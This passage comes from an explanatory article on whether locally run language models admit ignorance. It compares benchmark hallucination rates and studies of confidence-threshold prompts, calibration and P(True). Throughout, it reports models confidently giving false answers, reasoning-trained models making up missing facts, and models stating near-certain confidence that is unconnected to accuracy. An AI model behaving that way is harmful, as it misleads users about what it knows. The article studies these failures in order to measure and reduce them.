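| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.3% | 23.7% | 59.0% | −6 | 42% |
| Inkling Small (266B) | 30.5% | 44.0% | 25.5% | −13 | 41% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | −49 | 23% |

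Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B are about the same size. Over the 3,000 questions, Gemma gave 79 more right answers than Qwen but also 1,344 more wrong ones, so Qwen is a much better choice for someone who cannot check the answers.

The leading hosted models show that a model can reach a high net score by knowing more or by abstaining instead of guessing. Fable 5.1 gives a false answer to about 70% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with a hallucination rate of 29% for Qwen. Three quarters of Fable's full answers are still correct because it knows so much. Gemini 4 Carbon knows somewhat less, but its hallucination rate is 11%. A small model can't store as much knowledge as Fable, but its size doesn't prevent it from abstaining as often as Gemini does.

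Versions 1 and 1.1 use different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable, but three models tested on both changed by only 3 or 4 points. Gemma 4 31B fell from −45 to −49, Inkling Small fell from −9 to −13, and Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. Qwen3.8-27B scored 36 points higher on version 1.1 than Qwen3.5-27B did on version 1. The different questions probably don't account for most of that gain, though its exact size is uncertain.

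Some of that improvement probably came earlier, with Qwen3.6-27B. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) compares it with Meta's 30-billion-parameter model of that name on version 1 of the test. Muse Glimmer had a hallucination rate of 82%, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6-27B. Muse Glimmer's net score was −33, which, combined with its hallucination rate, implies that it got about 27% of the questions right and 60% wrong. Artificial Analysis says Muse Glimmer's accuracy matched its peers'. If Qwen3.6-27B also got about 27% right, its net score was around −9, already close to GPT-5's.

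The overall index is a poor guide to how much a model guesses, because only 5% of the current index depends on the hallucination rate. Qwen4-35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini have high scores but could guess almost any amount. The results for Qwen3.8-27B can't be assumed to apply to Qwen4-35B-A3B either, even though the same company trained both.

### What size changes

Jackson and colleagues found in their original comparison that accuracy clearly rises with total parameters among open-weight models. But larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and size alone did not predict the net score. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for example, had a better net score than other models of its size and some larger ones.

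Results from 2026 show the same pattern. The table below uses version 1. The figures for the 2.6- and 9-billion-parameter models and for Inkling Small come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Some entries are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate or net score.

| Model | Total parameters | Right | Wrong | Net score | Right among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 billion | 8% | 20% | −12 | 28% |
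| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 16% | 69% | −53 | 19% |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 27% | 60% | −33 | 31% |
| Inkling Small | 266 billion | 31% | 40% | −9 | 44% |

Accuracy rises at every step, but the net score falls before recovering. Qwen3.5-9B gets twice as many questions right as MiniCPM5-2B, but also more than three times as many wrong. MiniCPM5-2B attempts only 29% of the questions.

The larger and smaller versions of a model can also guess at similar rates. Thinking Machines' full-sized Inkling got 40% of the questions right, compared with 31% for Inkling Small, and had a slightly higher hallucination rate, 63% compared with 57%. Its better net score, 2 compared with −9, came entirely from its higher accuracy.

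Among models for 16 GB cards, gpt-oss-20b had the weakest result. It scored −63 at high reasoning effort, which means at least 63% of its replies were wrong. The model is capable and fits easily on such a card, but its unaided answers to obscure questions are very unreliable.

### The model with a 1% hallucination rate

With reasoning turned off, MiniCPM5-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, had a hallucination rate of 1%, the lowest on the version 1 leaderboard that accompanies the work of Jackson and colleagues. The next lowest was 12%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives MiniCPM5-1B a net score of −1.

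These two figures imply that the model got no more than 1% of the questions right. A hallucination rate that rounds to 1% means that at most 1.5% of its replies were wrong, and a net score that rounds to −1 means that wrong answers exceeded right ones by at least half a percentage point. Leaving partly correct replies aside, the model answered at most 2.5% of the questions, or about 150 out of 6,000, and at most 40% of those answers were right.

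A user on the discussion page of OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* asked how such a small model could beat the leading hosted ones, and called it "almost the ideal Database/Knowledge Retrieval Engine". The reply, apparently from the developers, was that most of the questions are beyond a model of this size and that it gets its low rate by often declining to answer. They had left the result out of the model's description for that reason. They recommend reading the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered.

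A model that cannot answer these questions is still right to decline them. Other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters guess instead. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored −89, and MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, which Artificial Analysis treats as MiniCPM5-1B's predecessor, scored −85. Nearly all the answers the older MiniCPM model gave were false. The two MiniCPM models are close in size, so the difference between them must come mostly from how OpenBMB trained them.

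AA-Omniscience doesn't show whether MiniCPM5-1B declines only the questions it would get wrong. A program that printed "I don't know" every time would score 0, one point better than the model. Testing this would require easy questions for the model to answer as well as hard ones for it to decline, and AA-Omniscience excludes easy questions by design. The model got at most 60 questions right. If it could have answered 3% of the questions, or 180, then it declined at least two thirds of the ones it could have answered. But the published figures would look the same if it could have answered only the ones it got right. A user could find out more by asking the model for 50 well-known facts.

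### Whether the abstentions fall on the right questions

Qwen3.8-27B gave 1,229 full answers, enough to better judge whether it abstained at random. If it had, its answers would have been right about as often as if it had answered every question. Nobody has published its accuracy when it answers every question, but Gemma 4 31B is a rough substitute because it is similar in size and answered 88% of the questions. Gemma 4 31B got 23% of its full answers right.

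At that rate, Qwen3.8-27B would have got about 9% of all questions right if it had abstained at random, but it got 17%. So unless Qwen knows much more than Gemma, it abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. It also seems to have lost few right answers by abstaining, since Gemma, which hardly abstained, got only 20% of the questions right.

MiniCPM5-2B probably also abstains selectively. 28% of its full answers were right, compared with 19% for Qwen3.5-9B, which answered nearly everything. MiniCPM5-2B has 2.6 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Qwen3.5-9B, so it should have done worse if it had chosen which questions to answer at random.

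Both comparisons use one model to estimate what another would have done, even though developers train their models on different text. Anyone who runs a model locally can test it directly by asking it the same questions twice, once allowing it to abstain and once requiring an answer, and then checking how many of the answers it had withheld were wrong.

More than half of Qwen3.8-27B's full answers were wrong, even though it had already set aside the questions it was least able to answer. Either its confidence is only weakly related to what it knows, or it answers at too low a level of confidence. A stricter threshold would help if its confidence is reliable, but otherwise would mostly remove right answers along with wrong ones.

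Results also vary by subject. In the original comparison, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics. The local model with the best overall score may therefore not be the best for legal questions, and its abstentions on them may not be as appropriate as they are overall.

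### A new version can guess more

The Qwen models of around 27 billion parameters have become more cautious, but the company's much stronger Max model has become less cautious. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Qwen3.8 Max has a hallucination rate of 40%, up from 23% for Qwen3.7 Max. Both get about 31% of the questions right.

The newer model answered about 28% of all questions incorrectly, up from about 16% for the older model. About two thirds of the older model's full answers were right, but only a little over half of the newer model's were. The published net score fell by 10 points, slightly less than the drop calculated from these rounded figures.

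With the same upgrade, the model's Intelligence Index score rose from 46 to 56, and it became much better at office work. In one test of such work, it took 64 steps per task, up from 14. Training a model to keep working until it has a result might also make it more reluctant to give up on a factual question, though the scores are not enough to tell whether that happened here.

A user who saw only the headline score would have expected Qwen3.8 Max to be more dependable in every respect. Local users can test both versions before switching and keep the old one for factual work if the new one guesses more.

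### Reasoning before answering

More reasoning does little to help a model answer questions about facts it doesn't know, such as a person's birthday, because it cannot deduce them. GPT-5's net score was the same at low and medium effort, and Fable 5.1's accuracy rose only from 67% to 68% between its two highest settings. Artificial Analysis concluded in April that reasoning effort alone would not close the gap between the small models and GPT-5.

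Reasoning could still help a model decide whether to answer. The model might recall a name, check it against the rest of the question and find that it doesn't fit. But it might also use the extra steps to make a guess look plausible. The effect depends on what the developer rewarded in training, so it has to be measured for each model. Qwen3.8-27B's published figures are for its highest reasoning setting, so it may not abstain as often if a user turns reasoning off to save time.

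The evidence that reasoning can do harm comes mainly from questions that have no answer.

### Questions that nobody can answer as they stand

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 datasets and tests 20 models, both open-weight and hosted. Its questions cover unknown answers, false premises, missing information, matters of opinion and outdated facts. For some of the datasets, the researchers removed essential information from ordinary mathematics and science problems. A made-up example is "Anna buys apples at 2 dollars each. How much does she pay?" The right reply is to ask how many apples she bought.

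The datasets also include questions that have answers, so a model cannot do well by abstaining on every question. For questions without answers, the main measure is how often the model abstains.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at recognizing when a question can't be answered. On obscure facts, by contrast, larger models give more right answers. The difference makes sense, because noticing that the number of apples is missing takes no stored knowledge. The model has to check whether the question can be answered before it starts calculating.

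They also compared models given extra training in reasoning with similar models without it. One of the reasoning-trained models, s1.1-32B, is small enough to fit on a consumer card at 4 bits. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, and it lowered abstention even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training usually concentrates on.

This may be because nearly every problem in such training has an answer that a program can check. A model that always looks for a solution earns more reward than one that sometimes stops to ask for missing information, so it may make up a number of apples and carry on. The final answer then follows correctly from an assumption the user never made, so a polished chain of steps is not evidence that the question was answerable.

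The finding is from 2025 and covers particular models, so it does not prove that reasoning always reduces abstention. Qwen3.8-27B abstains fairly often on obscure facts at its highest reasoning setting, which is a reason to doubt such a rule. But the two tests measure different abilities. A model can learn to decline when it can't recall a name and still fail to notice that an arithmetic problem is missing a number. A good AA-Omniscience score is therefore weak evidence about how a model would handle the question about the dog's medicine.

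In everyday use, how a model handles incomplete questions may matter more than how it handles obscure ones. People seldom ask about obscure facts, but they often leave out details such as their operating system when they ask how to fix a fault. A fair test includes a complete and an incomplete version of each question. A model that answers both has missed the gap, and one that asks for more information both times is being cautious without recognizing which question is incomplete.

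Another Artificial Analysis test, AA-PersonalityBench, measures how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. Qwen3.8-27B scored 73 for organization and 34 for transparency, which appears to be the index that covers being truthful, acknowledging uncertainty and avoiding flattery. Because the transparency score combines three qualities, it doesn't show how often the model admits doubt, but it gives no reason to think that the model's restraint on AA-Omniscience carries over to ordinary conversation.

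### Answers about a supplied text in four languages

A model can also make things up when it has been given a text that contains the answer. In 2026, researchers tested five open-weight models, four of them with fewer than 35 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia articles in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. They counted an answer as hallucinated if any part of it departed from the text or contradicted itself.

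The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did worst, and up to 60% of its answers in Icelandic contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally had lower rates, and the 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Cogito did best in most languages. The 32-billion-parameter version would fit on a 24 or 32 GB card at 4 bits, so a home user could run one of the best models for this task.

The models hallucinated more often in languages with less available training text, most of all in Icelandic. This supports the earlier suspicion that small models are less reliable outside English, although the test covers how models use a text they are given, not what they recall from memory.

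The researchers used programs, rather than hand grading, to mark unsupported words in the models' output. They trained these programs to recognise false answers that they had created artificially. The programs may miss errors that differ from the artificial ones, and they may be less accurate in Icelandic than in English. The ranking of the models within one language is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages or the size of the gap between languages.

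MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience despite its small size, because a model can avoid errors on obscure facts by not answering. When a model is given a text that contains the answer, declining is no longer a good response, and the model has to read the text correctly. The model with the lowest published hallucination rate could therefore be one of the least suitable for answering questions about a user's own documents.

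### What "reliably" would require

A model that reliably admits what it does not know must meet two conditions. Its answers must be right often enough for the purpose, and it must still answer most of what it knows. The first condition depends on the harm a mistake would do. The scoring rule from the previous section makes this concrete, with 0 for always abstaining and a penalty for wrong answers that rises with the required confidence:

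| Model, version 1.1 | Score if answers must be 50% likely to be right | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +54 | about +45 | about +18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +46 | about +2 | about −130 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −6 | −54 | −196 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −49 | −185 | −596 |

Gemini 4 Carbon scores above zero even at 90%, so a model can meet a strict standard on questions this hard. Neither local model reaches zero in any column, so a user would lose less by never asking them such questions than by trusting every answer. For these scores, the prompt invited the models to admit ignorance but did not name a required level of confidence.

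Among the local models, MiniCPM5-1B scores closest to zero, at about −1 in the first column on the old version of the test. It meets the second condition only if it can answer almost nothing correctly, in which case a search engine would be more useful.

Qwen3.8-27B should do better on easier questions than its 42% on obscure ones, because it will have learned more of the answers. It is the best candidate among the local models with published results on version 1.1, and it may be reliable enough for well-known facts in English. Its score on obscure questions cannot confirm that, since a model could answer common questions well and still fail on facts it has only partly learned. Users most need an honest reply about those partly learned facts, which differ from one field to another.

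A reliable model would spot most questions that have missing information or a false premise, without challenging questions that are complete. *AbstentionBench* found no model of any size that had solved this problem in 2025. A newer model's higher index score or better record on obscure facts isn't enough to show that it has. For questions about a supplied text, the larger local models are the better choice, but a user working in a less widely used language should check a sample of answers against the text before relying on any of them.

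## Whether instructions make a model abstain at the right times

The easiest way to discourage a model from guessing is to add an instruction to the prompt, but this doesn't always help. The AA-Omniscience prompt invites models to say they don't know, and Gemma 4 31B still gave full answers to 88% of the questions. Other wordings have much larger effects and can make a small model abstain on nearly every question. But they give the user very little control over how likely the model must be to be right before it answers.

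### The effect of one added line

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the required confidence in the prompt. In November 2026, Moon tested whether small open models follow such an instruction. The main test used OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage of post-training, and Moon tested three stages of each model, for a total of 12 checkpoints. Moon also made exploratory comparisons with eight other models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the short factual questions came from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA.

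The study combined two additions to the prompt. The first is a rule, worded by Kalai and colleagues, that tells the model to abstain if its "probability of being correct" is below, for example, 75%, and gives an abstention 75% of the credit for a right answer. The second restricts the reply: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 of the questions.

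| Added to the prompt | Average of the 12 checkpoints | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 (14B) | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 7% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Rule at 50% | 24% | 8% | 19% | 17% | 66% |
| Rule at 75% | 20% | 6% | 17% | 16% | 67% |
| Rule at 90% | 19% | 5% | 19% | 14% | 66% |
| Line only | 54% | 52% | 42% | 18% | 57% |
| Line and rule at 50% | 93% | 90% | 63% | 38% | 79% |
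| Line and rule at 75% | 91% | 91% | 66% | 40% | 80% |
| Line and rule at 90% | 92% | 89% | 66% | 41% | 80% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make the checkpoints abstain more.

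A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't abstain much more, which could hide a response to the threshold. But Phi-4 had plenty of room to increase and went only from 38% to 41%. The number in the rule has almost no effect, although including a rule does matter, since the line alone produced 54% abstention and the line with any rule produced more than 90%.

Other changes in wording affected abstention far more than that number did. A paraphrase of the 75% rule that told the model to reply "I don't know" led to 35% abstention, while one that only told it to abstain led to 10%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to 55%. Asking for a reply of a few words cut abstention to 9%, even though the 75% rule was still in the prompt.

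Raising the threshold should only turn answers into abstentions. A model that declines a question at 75% but answers it at 90% can't be comparing one fixed estimate with the threshold. With the rule alone, the checkpoints reversed in this way at least once on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the finished OLMo 3 model did so on 40%. Adding the line reduced the average to 2%, mainly because the models then abstained on almost everything.

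With both the rule and the line, the checkpoints answered 7% to 9% of the questions and got 81% to 84% of those right. When the prompt forbade abstaining, they got 47% of all questions right. So the answers that remain with the line are much more accurate than average, but the line also suppresses most of the right answers the models could have given.

### Telling the model how likely it is to be right

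To follow a threshold, a model needs a way to abstain, an estimate of its chance of being right, and the ability to compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon isolated the comparison by supplying the estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct, and the threshold rule. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

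The study scored each model's response to the threshold from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for following it exactly. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, Phi-4 0.31, Qwen3-8B 0.15 and OLMo 3.1 32B 0.13, though on only 20 questions each. A model that responds gradually instead of switching at the threshold also scores well below 1. The finished OLMo 3 model, for example, did shift a little. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the stated probability above which it was more likely than not to give the answer rose from 55% to 68%.

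Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 therefore have some ability to compare a probability with a threshold, but how often they abstained barely changed when they had to judge their own answers without being given a probability. Either they can't produce a usable estimate of whether an answer is correct, or they don't use that estimate when deciding whether to abstain.

Some models did not rely on the supplied number alone, which weakens the test. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer. When the prompt mentioned a quiz question without specifying it, the average score rose from 0.04 to 0.18, and Tulu 3's checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found something similar in leading hosted models, which made better choices when given only the decision or when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and weighing the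 outcomes.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can make the comparison instead. In Moon's version, the model answers every question, and the program then obtains P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct. The program recalibrates this probability using questions with known answers, as the next section explains, and shows the answer only if the result exceeds the threshold.

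A higher threshold can then only reduce the number of answers. The 12 checkpoints answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The next table converts the study's results for four larger models at the 75% threshold into points per 100 questions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Rule alone | Rule and line | Outside threshold |
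|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −96 | +7 | +13 |
| Qwen3-14B | −50 | +10 | +24 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | −12 | +6 | +21 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −7 | +14 | +3 |

The rule alone is a poor choice for all four. The outside threshold beat the rule and line in all of the eight larger models except OLMo 3.1 32B. For the 12 smaller checkpoints, the outside threshold was clearly better at 50%, but the difference at 75% was too small to tell which was better.

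These results depend on calibrating with questions like the ones the model will face. When Moon calibrated the threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the checkpoints answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 75%. Only about 52% of those answers were right, which is worse than abstaining every time. The threshold calibrated on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA, where the checkpoints answered 11% of the questions and got nearly 90% of those right.

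A user who calibrates on general trivia and then asks about their own specialist field risks the first kind of failure, so the calibration questions should come from the intended use. There also have to be enough of them. At a 75% threshold, the finished OLMo 3 model lost points with 100 labelled questions and gained points with 200.

### Training on stated thresholds

Moon also tried to train the finished OLMo 3 model to follow the rule, using about 2,300 TriviaQA questions and LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Each prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%. The target response was an answer if the recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise.

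The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 4% at 60% and 1% at 75%. At a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered most often, it answered only 17%. So it had learned something about the two thresholds used in its training, but not the rule that connects them. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to about 94%.

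Training on four thresholds worked better. The model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, with almost no reversals. It also scored above zero at 40% and 60%, two thresholds not used in training. But at 75% it did no better than always abstaining, and the request for a short reply again made it answer 93% of the questions. Moon ran this version only once, and it also had 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

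Results may differ in other models. After training on two thresholds, Qwen2.5-7B scored +9 points per 100 questions at the 75% threshold, up from −5 before training, though this too was a single run. Someone who always needs the same level of confidence can train for that level alone. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that models trained for one fixed penalty outperformed a single model trained to adapt to any penalty.

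### How far Moon's results reach

Moon worked alone and fixed the hypotheses and tests before grading, but did not register them publicly. The comparisons with an outside threshold on the 12 checkpoints came later and are exploratory. The released code and model outputs let others check the analysis.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. None of them is among the leading local models of December 2026, and Qwen3.8-27B, which abstains far more than Gemma 4 31B on AA-Omniscience, might also respond better to a threshold. Nearly all the models answered without reasoning first. OLMo 3 Think was the only reasoning model given different thresholds in the finished form most people would use. It abstained on 35% of 100 questions with a 75% threshold and 38% with a 90% threshold, a difference that chance could easily explain.

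The questions were short, factual and answerable. A prompt might work better or worse on questions that leave out necessary information, or on long answers in which the model can get only some of the facts right.

Most runs also used the most likely output, whereas a home user's program usually picks tokens partly at random. In a smaller test with random sampling, the finished OLMo 3 model attempted each question five times. It either answered every time or abstained every time on only 45% of questions. A user who sees a model abstain on a question can't assume it will abstain when asked again.

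### Penalties, rewards and "Unknown" options

RiskEval, the test in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. The ten models, most of them hosted or too large for a consumer GPU, still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

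One of the ten models was Gemma-3n-E4B, a small open model from Google. Its stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 88%, but its calibration error implies that only about 3% of its answers were right. The researchers also applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence after it had answered. This reduced all ten models' losses at high penalties, but on Humanity's Last Exam each still did worse than if it had always abstained.

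The four hosted models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the threshold rose, though all four still scored below zero at 75% and 90%. RiskEval may have found so little change because its prompts stated only the penalty, leaving the model to work out the threshold. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in their prompts.

Rewarding abstention may work better than penalizing mistakes. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt to ask models for a confidence figure, tell them they would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and give them five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it guess to check whether the withheld answer would have been wrong.

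On PopQA, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when simply told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. With I-CALM it answered 45%, withholding 69% of the answers that would have been wrong and keeping 81% of those that were right. I-CALM made Llama much better at choosing when to abstain, and it also improved Qwen3-4B's choices. But 52% of the answers Llama gave were still wrong. The points announced in I-CALM make answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence, so Llama would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

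When the prompt omitted the principles, raising the penalty for mistakes from 1 to 100 left the share of wrong answers that GPT-5 mini withheld at about 47%, but raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased it to 78%. With a reward of 40, abstaining scored more than even a correct answer, yet the model still gave 68% of its correct answers. It was evidently responding to the emphasis on abstaining rather than calculating which choice would score higher.

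An instruction about abstaining can also make a model abstain too often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three hosted models logic problems whose correct answers were all "true" or "false", then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing the word with "Triangular" had nearly the same effect, so the models were using any third option to avoid choosing "true" or "false".

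Without the option, the models solved 66% of the problems they had declined when they had it. Guessing would have solved 50%, so they must have been able to work out about a third of them. The option was still useful, since the models chose it on 85% of problems that really had no answer. On multiple-choice questions with four ordinary options, it lowered accuracy by only about 1 point.

In Google's Gemma 4 family, instruction training made the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, much more likely to choose "Unknown" on solvable problems, but it had little of this effect on the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models. The larger models in Moon's study also tended to respond more to a stated probability. Neither result means that a larger model will set its own threshold correctly.

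An instruction works better when it describes the situation in which the model should abstain. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and let the models abstain. On questions it had reliably solved with the correct option present, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31% of the time when the prompt stated only the penalty, and 9% of the time when the prompt said there might be no valid option. Changing the penalty from half a point to 2 points made almost no difference.

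Qwen3-8B, which fits easily on a consumer card, did well with the explicit instruction. It picked a wrong option on 9% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 10% for GPT-5 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 5. However, only 77% of its replies were usable, and its wrong-option rate was 33% on questions from a wider range of subjects.

In all of these studies, how a prompt invites the model to abstain matters more than how high it sets the stakes. This gives local users a reason to prefer prompts that name the likely problem, such as "If the question leaves out something you need, ask for it", over prompts that threaten a large penalty.

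### Asking for a percentage

A user can also ask a model how likely its answer is to be right and decide what to do with the number, but small models report high confidence in nearly every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven such models. Six of them stated at least 95% confidence in more than 87% of the trials that produced a readable number, and two never gave a low figure in over 500 trials. Asking for one of ten confidence categories instead of a number didn't help, and it made the models worse at the task itself.

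Somewhat larger models also state high confidence in most of their answers. In Moon's study, Qwen3-8B stated 90% or more for 91% of its answers, Qwen3-14B for 87%, Phi-4 for 95% and OLMo 3.1 32B for 82%. A 75% threshold on stated confidence would let almost every answer through. Stated confidence also had little connection with what the models did. With the rule at 75%, the finished OLMo 3 model declined to answer 65% of the questions despite separately stating a confidence above 75% for each.

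Models may express doubt less reliably with numbers than with words or by abstaining. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it chose whether to abstain, and 80% when it gave a number.

Leading hosted models also tend to state high confidence, which is a problem only if their answers are right less often than that. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In the easier of two conditions, its answers in that range averaged 98.5% confidence, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 averaged 94.5% in the same range and was right 95% of the time.

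Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage can help it decide when to abstain, even if the percentage itself is not useful. When Zong and colleagues removed this request from their prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and it was worse at choosing which ones to decline.

A user can use test questions to correct a model's percentages. If 60% of the answers marked "95%" are right, 95% means 60% for that model on that kind of question. This correction doesn't help if the model gives nearly all answers the same number. In that case, the user could try another scale, such as 0 to 20. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) makes scales comparable by subtracting the lowest possible value and dividing by the range, so 15 out of 20 becomes 0.75.

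### Choosing a prompt for two kinds of mistake

In this scoring, a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. When a mistake loses 1 point, as in a pub quiz, answering raises the expected score only if confidence is above 50%. That threshold rises to 90% when a mistake loses 9 points, as a wrong setting on an expensive machine might. The next table converts the averages for Moon's 12 checkpoints into points per 100 questions. The first row counts every answer that was not right as wrong.

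| Approach | A wrong answer costs 1 | A wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −5 | about −425 |
| Rule and "I abstain" line | +5 | −5 |
| Outside threshold, calibrated on similar questions | +18 | +1 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 |

When both outcomes count equally, the rule and line together make a small model too cautious. It gives about 7 answers per 100 questions, although it could get 47 right. A milder prompt is a better starting point, for example:

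"If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'."

This led the 12 checkpoints to abstain on 55% of questions, close to the 53% they got wrong when they had to answer. Even so, a model may abstain on questions it would have answered correctly. The user can check this by asking the questions it withheld answers to again and requiring an answer. Some models also abstain too often, as Llama-3-8B did when given a similar instruction. The I-CALM prompt is worth trying for those models.

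When a mistake costs nine times as much, the stricter prompt is the better choice:

"Abstain if you are less than 90% likely to be right. Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

It cuts the average loss from about 425 points to 5. But only about 81% of the remaining answers are right, short of 90%, and changing the number in the prompt to 99% is unlikely to close the gap. The user still needs to check every answer before acting on it.

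The same prompt can be much riskier with another model. With the rule at 75% and the line in place, Phi-4 answered 60% of the questions, and its score implies that about 78% of those answers were right. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, Phi-4 would lose about 75 points overall per 100 questions. Users for whom mistakes are serious therefore need to test the prompt on the model they plan to run.

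## Estimating confidence from outside the answer

When a model doesn't follow the threshold in its prompt, a program can still apply one if it has a number that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Local users have more such numbers to choose from, because many hosted services hide both token probabilities and activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Programs such as llama.cpp can report the probability of every token in an answer, and research software exposes activations.

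### The probability of the answer's tokens

The cheapest signal is available as soon as the answer is finished. Suppose a model answers the birthday question with "15 June" in two tokens, which had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Their product is 0.54. Longer answers have smaller products, so programs usually take an average per token, here √0.54, or 0.73. Researchers often report the inverse of this average, called perplexity:

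perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) ÷ N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the N tokens. The example gives 1.36, and lower values mean more confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter is enough.

This signal needs no extra passes through the model. Cacioli used it on an AMD RX 7900 GRE, a consumer card with 16 GB of memory, through the Python version of llama.cpp.

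Its main weakness is that it mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording, a problem that *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes. A model that has stored the date may still split its probability between "15 June" and "June 15". Asking for a short answer in a fixed format reduces the problem.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) introduced P(True). After the model has answered, a new prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The program reads the probability the model gives to the letter for "true" and ignores the reply. Models may favour one letter, so Moon asks twice with the letters swapped and averages the two probabilities. The model only has to process two short prompts and generate almost no text.

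Kadavath and colleagues tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were better at judging their own answers. Showing a model several of its other attempts also improved its judgment. The probabilities models gave for their answers being correct were less well calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples.

The evidence on P(True) conflicts for small models. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets. The average AUROC of P(True) was between 0.48 and 0.58, which is close to chance. In Moon's study, however, answers that passed a 50% threshold on recalibrated P(True) were right 71% of the time, compared with 47% of all answers. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so users need to test P(True) on their own model.

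### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

A program can also ask the model the same question several times with random sampling. A model that gives the same date five times is more likely to have stored it than one that gives five different dates. For dates and numbers, the program can count how many samples match the most common answer. Sentences are harder to compare because they can state the same fact in different words.

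Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers by meaning:

1. Sample several answers, for example five.
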